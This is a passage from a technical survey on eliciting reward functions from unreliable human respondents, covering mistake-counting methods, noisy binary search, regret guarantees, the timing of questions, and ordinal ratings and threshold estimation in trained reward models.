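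Switching to another model after a contradiction has had mixed results. On the poster for the same work, Adam and Destercke report that a more complex model lowered the loss only from 0.095 to 0.068, perhaps because it had too many new parameters to estimate. When the right model had as many parameters as the wrong one, the loss fell from 0.103 to 0.006. Switching also requires determining whether the model or the answers caused the contradiction, which they describe as a difficult problem.

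The respondent may be able to resolve the contradiction. Destercke proposes that the system explain a recommendation by showing the answers behind it and ask whether one of them was wrong. A carer shown a "no" at 0.5 next to a "yes" at 0.55 might see at once which was the mistake. He describes this work as only just begun.

### Counting mistakes

If every answer has the same confidence c and the system multiplies possibilities, a reward function that contradicts m answers has a possibility of (1 − c)^m. The nested sets then depend only on how many answers each reward function contradicts. Escamocher and colleagues use this number directly, so they need no confidence levels. Their method finds the smallest number of answers that any reward function contradicts, and keeps every reward function that contradicts at most k more than that.

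| Reward of B | Contradicted answers |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 2 |
| 0.55 to 0.8 | 1 |
| above 0.8 | 2 |

With k = 0, the system keeps two intervals, [0.3, 0.5] and [0.55, 0.8]. A policy's regret is a convex function of the reward, so its maximum is at 0.3 or 0.8, and the gap between the intervals doesn't affect it. The minimax-regret policy takes B 60% of the time and has a maximum regret of 1.2. With k = 1, every reward from 0 to 1 remains plausible, and minimax regret returns to 2.5, its value before the four answers. Two more "yes" answers at 0.5 would shrink the set to [0.5, 1] and settle the decision in favour of B.

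If the respondent makes at most k mistakes in total, the true reward function stays in the set, so true regret cannot exceed max regret. Unlike widened bounds, this guarantee covers mistakes of any size.

More than k wrong answers are usually harmless too, because false candidates contradict even more answers than the truth does. By the formula of Escamocher and colleagues, if p is 0.1, a candidate that disagrees with the truth on 20 queries contradicts 16 more answers than the truth on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. A difference of two or less would be more than five standard deviations below that average.

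### Accuracy and speed against the Bayesian method

Escamocher and colleagues simulated users who chose among 1,000 options and gave a wrong answer 10% of the time. They used k = 2 and stopped when all remaining candidates agreed on the best option, which is equivalent to zero max regret over those candidates. They compared the method with the Bayesian approach of Viappiani and Boutilier and with minimax regret under hard constraints. Accuracy is the share of 100 runs in which a method recommended the user's favourite option.

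| Criteria | Counting: queries, accuracy | Bayesian: queries, accuracy | Hard constraints: queries, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10.7, 100% | 12.1, 97% | 4.6, 60% |
| 4 | 22.2, 100% | 17.9, 99% | 7.8, 34% |
| 5 | 30.4, 97% | 26.5, 97% | 11.9, 34% |
| 6 | 35.9, 100% | 35.9, 100% | 16.7, 28% |

Counting was about as accurate as the Bayesian method and needed a similar number of queries, but it took 0.038 seconds per query instead of 2.6 to 5.5. With six criteria, a slower rule that chooses queries to split the remaining candidates as evenly as possible reduced the average number of queries to 28.4, at 4.8 seconds each. The method also requires finding the best option for every candidate in advance, which took 8 to 40 seconds.

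The low accuracy of hard constraints is roughly what we would expect if a single mistake usually ruins the result. For the four numbers of queries shown, the chances of making no mistakes are 62%, 44%, 28% and 17%.

With four criteria and more candidates, counting found the favourite in every run for error rates up to 15%, but in only 94% of runs at 20% and 88% at 25%. Escamocher and colleagues recommend a larger k for noisier respondents, so choosing k requires a rough idea of p, even though the method does not need p for its calculations. The simulations did not include errors from rough knowledge.

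### How large k has to be

Escamocher and colleagues prove that the probability of recommending the wrong option tends to zero as k grows. The method also stops eventually with probability 1, provided that it keeps returning to every possible query. The proof requires independent errors with a probability below some limit ρ < 1/2. It also requires a candidate that answers every query as the true preferences would, which is a strong assumption because the method considers only a random sample of candidates. With N candidates, the proof gives this limit on the probability of a wrong recommendation:

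N · λ^(k+1) / (1 − λ), where λ = exp(−2(1/2 − ρ)²)

For the 4,000 candidates in the main tests and ρ = 0.1, the limit falls below 5% only once k reaches 39. At the value used, k = 2, the limit is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

The gambler's ruin problem gives a sharper limit, though this argument is not in the paper. Each query on which the truth and a false candidate disagree adds a mistake to the truth with probability p and to the false candidate with probability 1 − p. The chance that the truth's mistake count ever rises more than k above the false candidate's is at most (p/(1−p))^(k+1), which is 1/729 for p = 0.1 and k = 2. Summed over 4,000 candidates, the limit is less than 1% at k = 5.

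For a logistic respondent, the protection depends on the threshold. With κ = 10 and B worth 0.6, the corresponding chance for k = 2 is about 5% if the answers disagree only on queries at 0.5, but 32% if they disagree only on queries at 0.5625. As thresholds approach the true reward, the error rate approaches one half, and no fixed k is enough. Queries this close to the true reward matter for the policy only if the reward is also close to the point where the best action changes.

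### Counting mistakes in a planning problem

Escamocher and colleagues sample their candidates because the exact set is a union of many pieces. Sampling would work poorly for the hand-washing device. Halving the range of each of its 12 numbers divides the possible reward functions into 4,096 cells, so a sample of 4,000 could not put a candidate in every cell.

Bound queries make the exact set manageable because each answer concerns only one reward. The opponent can divide the k extra mistakes among the rewards in any way, and each division gives a box spanning the lowest to the highest plausible value of each reward. With k = 2, there are 78 boxes for 12 rewards, but 405,450 for the 900 rewards of the computing-centre problem.

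A simpler version allows k extra mistakes for each reward separately. This gives a single box that contains all the others, so the guarantee still holds and the ordinary minimax-regret algorithms apply unchanged. This version is more conservative, and the system may need several more answers about each important reward before that reward's interval shrinks.

### Why consistent errors escape both methods

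Both methods detect errors only through contradictions, so they miss the errors of a respondent who firmly believes that B is worth 0.45 and always answers accordingly. A reward of 0.45 keeps a possibility of 1, so the degree of inconsistency is zero. After three "no" answers at 0.5, mistake counting with k = 2 excludes everything above 0.5. The system then always chooses A and reports a max regret of 0, although the true regret is 1. The convergence proof does not apply, because this respondent's error rate at 0.5 is 100%.

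The possibilistic method does slightly better if it combines answers by taking the lowest possibility. The reported regret then stays at 1.5 however often the respondent repeats a "no" with confidence 0.7. If the system multiplies possibilities instead, three such answers reduce the reported regret to 0.135.

A direct choice between A and B might expose the error, but counting contradicted answers can still favor the wrong rewards. Suppose the respondent correctly picks B after four "no" answers at 0.5. A reward above 0.5 contradicts those four answers, while one below 0.5 contradicts only the direct choice. With k = 2, the system keeps the lower rewards and treats the one accurate answer as the mistake.

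## Choosing what to ask, and how often, when precision is limited

Better questions cannot correct a respondent who is consistently wrong about B, but they can reduce the effect of random errors. The elicitation loop does the reverse. It chooses thresholds as if every answer were exact, so it moves them towards the true reward, where people answer least reliably. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, point out the same difficulty in finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, because the error rate shoots up near the right dose. (Calculations below that name no source are original, and they assume independent errors unless stated otherwise.)

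After a mistake, the questions get easier. If the respondent wrongly says "no" at 0.5, the next thresholds are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. All of these are further from B's reward of 0.6 than 0.5 was, so the respondent will probably say "yes" each time. A long run of "yes" answers doesn't contradict the "no", but it weakly suggests that the "no" was wrong. If B's reward were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, a perfect respondent would say "yes" six times in a row in only 1 of 64 cases. After such a run, the system could use one query to ask about 0.5 again.

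### Repeating a question

The simplest protection is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With a flip probability p of 0.1, a majority of five is wrong only if at least three answers are wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Four halvings then all succeed with 97% probability, compared with 66% for single answers.

The system can stop as soon as three answers agree, which takes 3.3 answers on average and leads to the same decisions as collecting all five. It can instead keep asking until one answer leads the other by a fixed number. A lead of two takes 2.4 answers on average and gives an error rate of 1.2%, and a lead of three takes 3.7 and gives 0.14%.

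Repeating a question helps much less when the error depends on distance. For a logistic respondent with κ = 10, a single answer about B at 0.5625 is wrong 41% of the time, and a majority of five is still wrong 33% of the time. Reducing the error to 1% would take about 150 repetitions. No carer would put up with this, and it would rarely be worthwhile, because the decision between A and B depends on whether B is above 0.5, not 0.5625.

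*Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions* (Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues, 2025) reduces the risk of error without repeating questions. It replaces the two separate halves of the interval with halves that overlap. A larger overlap lowers the risk of error but requires more questions. If each answer keeps 60% of the interval instead of 50%, narrowing the interval tenfold takes 4.5 answers on average instead of 3.3. If every reward from 0 to 1 is equally likely and κ is 10, the chance that the first answer excludes the true reward falls from 14% to 6%. An overlap that shrinks with the interval gives less protection as the search continues, whereas a fixed tolerance ε keeps its protection but stops the interval from shrinking below 2ε.

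### Noisy binary search

Information theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s as noisy binary search. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes the version that Horstein analysed. A sender transmits a number over a channel that flips each bit with probability p, and can see which bit arrived. Each time, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's current beliefs. In reward elicitation, the respondent is the sender and the system is the receiver.

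The resulting method is called probabilistic bisection. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, set it out in steps that carry over directly to bound queries:

1. Start with a probability density over the possible rewards, such as a uniform one.
2. Ask whether the reward is at least the median of this density.
3. After a "yes", multiply the density above the median by 2(1 − p) and the density below it by 2p. After a "no", do the opposite.
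4. Find the new median and go back to step 2.

Half of the probability lies on each side of the median, so the factors of 2 keep the total at 1. The update is ordinary Bayesian updating. The new part is the choice of threshold, which is the middle of the probability rather than the middle of an interval. This lets the search return to a region that an earlier answer made unlikely. Suppose that p is 0.1 and that the respondent gets the first question about B wrong but the next four right:

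| Threshold | Answer | Probability that B is above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | no (wrong) | 10% |
| 0.278 | yes | 18% |
| 0.401 | yes | 32% |
| 0.470 | yes | 58% |
| 0.571 | yes | 92% |

The fifth threshold is above 0.5 again, which the elicitation loop would never allow after a "no" at 0.5.

According to *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013), Jedynak and colleagues showed that asking at the median is the best possible strategy for reducing entropy when both kinds of mistake are equally likely. Each answer then removes 1 − H(p) bits of uncertainty on average, where

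H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

No yes-or-no question can remove more at that error rate. Narrowing an interval tenfold requires log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the number of answers rises steeply with p:

| Flip probability p | Bits per answer, at most | Answers to narrow an interval tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 28 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 114 |

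A respondent who errs one time in ten therefore needs about six answers instead of three or four. These are averages, and being confident in the result costs extra. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) credits Burnashev and Zigangirov with showing that a discrete version of Horstein's procedure makes the probability of error fall as fast as possible. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) separates the two costs in a lower bound on the average number of answers. To find the right one of n positions with a failure probability of at most δ, any method needs at least about

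(1 − δ) · log n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) · log((1 − p)/p))

answers, with all logarithms to base 2. The first term pays for finding the position and the second for being sure of it.

Plain repetition comes surprisingly close to this limit on a short scale. Divide the rewards from 0 to 1 into 16 equal cells, and run an ordinary binary search that repeats each question until one answer leads by three. With p = 0.1, this takes four thresholds and 15 answers on average, and ends in the wrong cell 0.55% of the time. For the same error rate, the two terms of the lower bound come to 7.5 and 5.9, or about 13 answers. (The bound is only exact for large n, so this is a rough comparison.)

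Gretta and Price's experiments support the same conclusion. With respondents who were, in effect, right only 60% of the time, their algorithm needed fewer answers than repetition only when there were more than about 1,000 positions. With a billion positions, it needed 2.3 times fewer. People can't tell a thousand levels of annoyance apart, so a reward elicitation system loses little by using repetition.

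### When the error rate is unknown or varies

Probabilistic bisection assumes that p is known and is the same at every threshold. According to *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017), the method may fail completely when the error rate is unknown and varies. The paper proposes asking several times at each threshold, so that the system can estimate the error rate and the target together.

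Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, model varying errors with a row of coins, sorted by their unknown probability of landing heads. The task is to find where this probability crosses a target level. For bound queries, each threshold is a coin, and the respondent's reward is the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Gretta and Price's version accepts any position where the probability is close enough to the target. This suits people with rough knowledge, since the system doesn't have to separate thresholds that the respondent cannot tell apart. With κ = 10, a threshold at which the respondent says "yes" between 40% and 60% of the time is within 0.04 of the reward.

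Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms are within a constant factor of the best possible, but the constants are large. Gretta and Price estimate that the better algorithm beats plain repetition only once the number of positions reaches about a hundred billion digits.

Gretta and Price instead run a Bayesian search and record the thresholds it visits. When many thresholds are close to the reward, the search may move among them without assigning a high probability to any one, so its final probabilities are a poor guide. However, they prove that a known share of the visited thresholds are good enough, so their algorithm picks a few thresholds spread through the record and tests those again.

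Frazier and colleagues make no assumption about the error rate except that the respondent is right more often than wrong. At each threshold, they keep asking until the lead of one answer over the other is large enough. After m answers, the required lead is

√(2m · ln((m + 1)/g))

where g/2 is the highest acceptable chance of a wrong decision. This rule is far too demanding for people. For a 5% chance of error (g = 0.1), even a respondent who never wavers has to answer the same question ten times. A respondent who is right 73% of the time, as at 0.5 with κ = 10, needs about 60 answers. If the threshold happens to equal the reward, the questioning may never end.

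Their analysis is still useful because it shows how much harder the problem becomes when errors depend on the distance to the target. With a constant error rate, the distance shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. When the error rate approaches one half near the target, Frazier and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√T, where T is the total number of answers. Halving the distance then takes slightly more than four times as many answers.

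### How many answers a reward needs

For the logistic respondent, there is a simple formula for this cost. If P is the probability of a "yes", one answer contributes κ²P(1 − P) to the Fisher information about the reward, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. This is largest when P is one half, where it equals κ²/4. The information from separate answers adds up, and the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than 1 divided by the total. So locating a reward to a standard error of η takes at least about

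n = 4/(κη)²

answers.

| κ | Error rate 0.1 from the threshold | Answers for η = 0.1 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12% | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 27% | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 38% | 16 | 64 | 256 |

The smallest numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the system already knows κ and roughly where the reward is.

Answers are most informative when the threshold is near the true reward, even though they are least reliable there. A "yes" at a threshold far below the reward is predictable, so it adds little information, whereas near the reward the balance between "yes" and "no" shifts quickly with the reward. Asking only at thresholds where the respondent is right 90% of the time would require 2.8 times as many answers for the same precision. Midpoint search therefore correctly moves towards the true reward, but it wrongly treats the answers it gets there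 as certain to be correct.

### From accurate rewards to a regret guarantee

When errors are random, no finite number of answers can guarantee a limit on regret, but a limit can hold with high probability. If every estimated reward is within e of the true one, the policy that is optimal for the estimated rewards has a true regret of at most 2e/(1−γ), by the same argument as for the tolerance ε. If each of the N estimates is off by more than e with probability at most δ/N, the chance that any of them is off by more than e is at most δ, so the regret limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

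For example, a problem with four states and two actions has eight rewards. If the rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, placing each reward in one of 16 cells and using the middle of the cell gives an e of 1/32. The regret is then at most 0.625, out of a maximum of 10. The table shows how many answers are needed for this limit to hold with at least 95% probability. For the logistic respondents, the numbers come from the formula for n and a normal approximation.

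| Respondent | Answers per reward | Answers in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never errs | 4 | 32 |
| Constant p = 0.1, repeated to a lead of three | 15 | 120 |
| Logistic, κ = 20 | 77 | 612 |
| Logistic, κ = 10 | 306 | 2,449 |

Asking 2,449 questions about eight rewards is impractical, but the calculation is pessimistic because it requires every reward to be accurate. Choosing a policy depends only on differences in value between policies, and independent errors in different rewards partly cancel in those differences. Suppose that every policy spends equal time in the four states. Two policies that differ in every state then differ by 2.5 uses of each of the eight pairs. If each reward has a standard error of η, the difference in value has a standard error of 2.5 · √8 · η, or about 7η, whereas errors of e in each reward add up to 20e in the worst case. Allowing for all 15 alternatives to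 the best policy, the logistic respondent with κ = 10 must give about 38 answers per reward, or about 300 in total.

That is an eighth of the earlier number but still too many. A practical system would also have to skip rewards that hardly affect the policy, as the current-solution rule does, and accept a looser limit on regret. Or it could try to raise κ by asking questions people can answer more precisely.

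### Asking while the experience is fresh

One way to get better answers is to ask at the right moment. In the heating system of Perrault and Boutilier, the user puts a price on the difference between two conditions, and the simulated answer is the true difference in immediate reward plus a normally distributed error. With the constants from their experiments, its standard deviation is

σ = 0.05 + 0.05 · [ d(x₀, x₁) + min_i 1.01^(t−i) · ( d(x₀, x_i) + d(x₁, x_i) ) ]

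Here x₀ and x₁ are the two conditions in the question, x_i is the condition the user experienced in hour i, t is the current hour, and d adds up the differences in temperature and other features. The first distance makes dissimilar conditions harder to compare. The second part finds the most helpful past experience, where the value of each experience falls by 1% an hour.

If the user compares the current condition with one that is one unit away, σ is 0.15. If the two conditions are one unit apart but both are 15 units from anything experienced recently, σ is 1.6. For a true difference of 0.1, the user gets the direction wrong 25% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second. Memory also fades quickly in this model, so a user who was in one of the two conditions about two weeks ago compares them no more precisely than a user who is now 15 units away from both. The system should therefore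 ask about a condition while the user is experiencing it, for example by asking about winter conditions during winter.

The cost of a question follows a similar formula, with an extra term when the two conditions are hard to tell apart and a minimum for the interruption. Because noise and cost both depend on where the user has been, the system cannot ask all its questions before planning, as Regan and Boutilier's does. Perrault and Boutilier give an extreme example in which only one of many states is rewarding. One free, reliable question would identify it, but the system can ask that question only in a special state that is costly to reach. As the number of states and the rewards grow, the value of the best policy without questions can fall towards zero while the value of going to the special state to ask grows without limit.

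In the 1,000-hour heating test, the version that asked only worthwhile questions paid $0.32 per question, and the version that asked every hour paid $0.35, so the selective version gained little from cheaper questions. It earned $892 in total, compared with $514 for a controller that did nothing and $1,248 for one that knew the user's rewards from the start, so it was still far from the best possible result. With discounting, of the versions that asked questions, only the selective one beat doing nothing (57.3). Asking every hour (48.0) and asking only at the start both did worse.

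In a second test, the weather changed from winter to summer after 500 hours and back to winter after 1,000. The value of the learned policies dropped by about 17% when summer began. The selective version then asked more questions, but it didn't when winter returned, because it already had good estimates for winter. The versions that had used up their questions could not adapt to summer.

These tests used real weather and electricity prices but simulated users, whose answers had exactly the kind of noise that the system assumed. For a carer, the model suggests asking about a needless prompt soon after one has happened. This seems sensible, but a carer who is still annoyed may exaggerate, and the model has no term for that bias.

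### Learning from an unreliable tutor

A system can also ask fewer questions by predicting the answers. *Interactive Q-Learning with Ordinal Rewards and Unreliable Tutor* (Weng, Busa-Fekete and Hüllermeier) extends interactive value iteration, which needs only the order of the rewards, to tutors who make mistakes. The system learns by trial and error how often each action leads to each kind of reward. To decide which of two actions is better, it has to compare the collections of rewards they lead to.

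The system models the probability that the tutor prefers one collection to another as a logistic function of the difference in their total values. It estimates the value of each reward by maximum likelihood. To measure the uncertainty in these estimates, it resamples the tutor's answers many times with replacement and fits the model to each sample. The spread of the results gives an interval for each reward. For a new comparison, the system uses these intervals to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the tutor would prefer the first collection. It asks the tutor only if that range includes one half.

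This procedure needs a batch of answers to start with. After a single answer, every random sample is identical, so the intervals have no width and the system appears certain.

Weng and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 100 to 500 states. On average, the learned policies did less than 1% worse than those from a version that always asked the tutor, and the tutor had to settle at most about a fifth of the comparisons. That can still be a lot of questions. The system ran for 100,000 steps with at least one comparison each, so a share of 8% would mean at least 8,000 questions. Weng and colleagues also don't report how often the simulated tutor was wrong, so it is hard to judge how much unreliability the method can handle.

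### Comparisons instead of numbers

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* argues that bound queries can be cognitively difficult to answer, and prefers to ask the tutor to compare collections of rewards, such as one r₁ and one r₃ versus two r₂. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data from users, and its own questions may be no easier. The amounts in each collection are expected discounted counts, so a real question might ask the tutor to compare 3.2 prompts and 1.7 delays with 2.5 prompts and 2.4 delays.

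The number of questions is similar to that for bound queries. The original version of the method needed about 170 comparisons on the hand-washing problem and about 189 on the computing-centre problem. Postponing questions, asking the most informative ones first and tolerating small errors in early iterations reduced these numbers to about 71 and 66, respectively. The tutor's answers were always correct in these tests.

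Comparing whole policies avoids unfamiliar units, but the carer would have to predict how each policy plays out. To address this, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, convert a policy query into a choice between trajectories, which are single runs of a policy. Their method worked better than earlier ways of choosing trajectories, particularly when the operator had only a few to compare. A carer could watch two recordings of the device at work and pick the better one, without separating immediate rewards from later consequences.

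A system can turn a threshold question into a choice between two options. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) use a parameter between 1 and 3 to express how much a user minds a classifier that names several possible classes instead of one. They halve the parameter's range by showing the user two classifiers that would be equally good if the parameter were at the midpoint. In the first question, one classifier gives the right class alone in 80% of cases. The other does so in 65% of cases and names a pair that includes the right class in a further 20%. A user who prefers the second has a parameter above 2. The user never sees the parameter, but the choice is as close as in any midpoint query. If the true parameter were 2.2, the two classifiers would differ in value by only 0.01.

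Comparisons also cannot reveal the zero point or unit of the rewards, which bound queries can. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best, and comparisons of equally long runs cannot detect either change. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* therefore sets the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, but regret is measured in units of reward. Unless those units are linked to something familiar, such as money or the carer's time, the system cannot determine whether a remaining regret of 0.5 is trivial or serious. Bound queries in the form of standard gambles have the same limitation, because their scale runs from the worst outcome to the best.

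Comparisons alone, like Chen and Liu's lotteries, cannot separate the scale of the rewards from the respondent's precision, so Weng and colleagues fix the precision at a constant. A sensible compromise would be to ask mostly comparisons, with a few bound queries in money to set the scale.

### When to stop asking

If regret and the cost of a question are in the same units, questioning should continue only while the expected fall in regret exceeds the cost of asking. Perrault and Boutilier apply this rule to one question at a time. But the two-action example showed that two answers can be useful together even when a single answer has no value, so the rule should compare the total benefit of a short series of questions with its total expected cost.

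We can work this out exactly for the decision between A and B, with a uniform prior and p = 0.1. Suppose the system keeps asking about B at 0.5 and stops when one answer has a large enough lead.

| Lead of one answer over the other | Chance that the leading answer is wrong | Expected regret if the system stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.003 |

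Further questions cannot reduce expected regret by more than the amount in the last column, so the system should certainly stop when one question costs more than that. Going from a lead of one to a lead of two takes 1.4 more questions on average and lowers expected regret by 0.22, or about 0.15 per question. So if a question costs between 0.03 and 0.15, the system should stop at a lead of two.

The right number of questions also depends on how long the policy will be used. With a γ of 0.99 instead of 0.9, every figure in the last column is ten times as large, because the same mistake loses value over many more steps. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the system should then keep asking until it reaches a lead of three.

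## Threshold judgements in trained reward models

A table of reward intervals needs a row for every state-action pair, which is impossible when the state is a camera image or the action is a written reply. Developers then train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict how people would judge an action, a reply or a whole run of behaviour, and search for a policy that scores well on it. The people who supply the labels rarely see a threshold b, but they still make threshold judgements, with the same rough knowledge and the same slips as a respondent to bound queries. (Calculations that name no source are again original.)

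### A rating as four bound queries

Somebody who gives an action four points out of five has in effect said "yes" at the thresholds for two, three and four points and "no" at the threshold for five. A label of "acceptable" or "not acceptable" answers a single bound query. Let τ_j be the reward at which the rater is equally likely to give at least j points or fewer. The logistic response model for bound queries then carries over, with τ_j in place of b:

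Pr(rating ≥ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(r − τ_j)))

Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. The probability of exactly j points is Pr(rating ≥ j) minus Pr(rating ≥ j + 1). Suppose the thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, κ is 10, and action B from the two-action example is worth 0.6:

| Rating of B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 2% | 10% | 38% | 38% | 12% |

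A rating gives the system much less information than four separate answers would, because the four answers it implies all come from one impression of B and share its error. Measured by Fisher information, this rating gives 18% more than one bound query at 0.6, and no number of extra levels could raise that above 33%. The advantage of a rating is that nobody has to find the right threshold first. A bound query at 0.2 would give about 6% as much information as the rating. But all this assumes that the system has the rater's thresholds, which raters hardly ever state.

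*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the thresholds along with the rewards for language models. Raters compare two replies on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", so the model has six thresholds on the difference between the two rewards. On 448 test examples, the trained model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Training the reward model by older methods and fitting the thresholds afterwards gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%.

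Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that this kind of training has no best finite solution if some set of rewards and thresholds correctly predicts every training label, because multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by a constant above 1 always improves the fit. The estimate of κ from the elicitation loop became infinite for much the same reason. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this, so the scale of the rewards depends partly on the penalty.

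When the new model ranks two replies wrongly, its scores differ by 0.501 on average, compared with 3.827 for a model trained on plain comparisons. This result is hard to interpret because a smaller scoring scale would shrink the differences even if the model's judgement were no better. The number of wrong rankings, which doesn't depend on the scale, fell from 433 to 282.

### Raters with different thresholds

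In the formula for a rating, the probability depends only on r − τ_j. Suppose one person rates only A and another, stricter person rates only B, with every threshold 0.15 higher than the first person's. The strict rater's ratings of B, which is worth 0.6, have the same distribution as the first rater's ratings of something worth 0.45. A system that assumes common thresholds therefore estimates B's worth at 0.45 and always takes A, for a true regret of 1, and collecting more ratings only increases its confidence in the wrong estimate.

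In general, adding the same constant to all of one rater's thresholds and to the rewards of everything that person rated leaves every probability unchanged. Only items shared with other raters can resolve this ambiguity. If the strict rater also rates A, worth 0.5, those ratings look like the first rater's ratings of something worth 0.35. The gap of 0.15 must come from the rater, so B is better than A after all. Two raters don't need to have rated the same items, as long as a chain of other raters and shared items connects them. One constant for the whole group remains unknown, but it shifts every reward equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

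With κ = 10 and thresholds spaced as above, two raters would both have to rate about 27 of the same items for the system to estimate the difference in their strictness with a standard error of 0.05. This assumes that each person is equally strict about everything. A carer who is strict about calls and lenient about prompts gives the same ratings as a carer who really minds calls more.

Comparing two replies avoids part of the problem, because a lenient rater presumably overrates both and the leniency cancels in the difference. People can still disagree about how large a difference must be to count as "significantly better", but Afsharrad and colleagues fit one set of thresholds to all their raters. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that graded comparisons have a statistical advantage over plain ones if the labels are unbiased, an assumption they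 justify by the wisdom of the crowd. This assumption is plausible for a large pool of raters whose errors cancel, but less so for the single carer of a forgetful person.

People's rating scales can vary widely. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate 100 short runs of a simulated robot in one or both of two tasks, and let them choose how many levels to use. Their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, so they did not have to reconcile one person's thresholds with another's.

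Their method doesn't require known thresholds either. It takes one run from each rating level, ranks these runs by predicted total reward, and adjusts the network until the ranking matches the ratings. Older rating-based methods give each level a lower and an upper boundary. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets the boundaries so that each level contains as many predicted rewards as the rater put runs there. This adapts to a strict rater, but a rater who happened to see poor runs also gives many low ratings. Pooling the ratings of two such people would bring back the confusion between strict rating and poor runs.

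### Training on wrong labels

The solutions of Kharyal and colleagues' method are all the reward functions that put every higher-rated run above every lower-rated one. They prove that this set contains the person's true reward function and cannot be narrowed without further assumptions. It is a feasible reward set under another name, and the proof likewise assumes that the ratings contain no errors, so one run placed in the wrong level can exclude the true reward function.

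The study's participants often gave different ratings to runs that earned similar totals under the task's built-in reward. The differences could be mistakes, or they could reflect things the participants cared about that the built-in reward left out. The study provides no way to separate the two. Even so, policies trained on these ratings learned faster and earned more of the built-in reward than policies trained with fixed boundaries, and did only slightly worse than policies trained on noise-free simulated ratings. So the method tolerated some inconsistency that its theory assumes does not occur.

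Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately added errors to between 25% and 100% of the labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones did no measurable harm, and the model still learned something useful with half of them replaced. When they instead moved labels by one level, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when they moved every label. The score with the original labels was 0.843. They say the score held up because the learned thresholds absorb the shift.

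That explanation agrees with the formula, but it also implies a risk. If thresholds can absorb a systematic error in the labels, they can also absorb a real difference in reward. The version of the model that scored 0.843 has thresholds that are symmetric around zero, so they can all move outwards or inwards but cannot all move in the same direction. They should therefore correct well for raters who exaggerate every preference, and less well for raters who favour whichever reply comes first.

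In robotics, the rater may be a model instead of a human. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) collects ratings from Google's Gemini for three tasks on a real robot arm, such as opening a drawer. It also tests label smoothing on corrupted labels, which means training the network towards slightly less than full certainty in each label. This resembles assuming a small constant flip probability, so it should suit slips better than errors from rough knowledge, which gather around the thresholds.

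### People who call two options equal

A person may also say that two options are equally good. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) simulates such people to teach a robot arm how, for example, a stove's heat should change the distance it keeps. The simulated person calls two states equal if their values differ by at most ε, and otherwise picks one according to a logistic model with κ = 20.

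Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tried three values of the tolerance ε in one of their three environments and found nearly identical learning curves. They kept the largest, 0.01, as the most realistic, with each feature on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of ε could hardly matter at 0.01, because few pairs differ by so little. When they tested the learned rewards, they left out pairs whose members were within ε of each other, and on average 956 of 1,000 pairs remained. The unsure ranges that Cubitt and colleagues measured for lotteries correspond to an ε of 0.075 to 0.125, about ten times as large. A tolerance of 0.01 would make 2% of random pairs equal, and a tolerance of 0.1 would make 19% equal, if values were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

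The two parts of the simulation also fit together oddly. If two states differ by 0.011, the simulated person always notices that they differ, but picks the worse one 45% of the time. A real person that unsure would surely call the states equal.

During training, an answer of "equal" pushes the two predicted values together, as if the difference were exactly zero rather than anything up to ε. This is harmless when ε = 0.01, but at 0.1 it would erase real differences, although a network fitting many answers at once may recover some of them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also tested their method on 12 real people, who each answered 100 queries about each of two features. The participants judged the trained features to be closer to their preferences than the untrained ones. About half of them shared a broadly similar preference for each feature, and the rest had individual variants.

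### Reward models that separate equal answers

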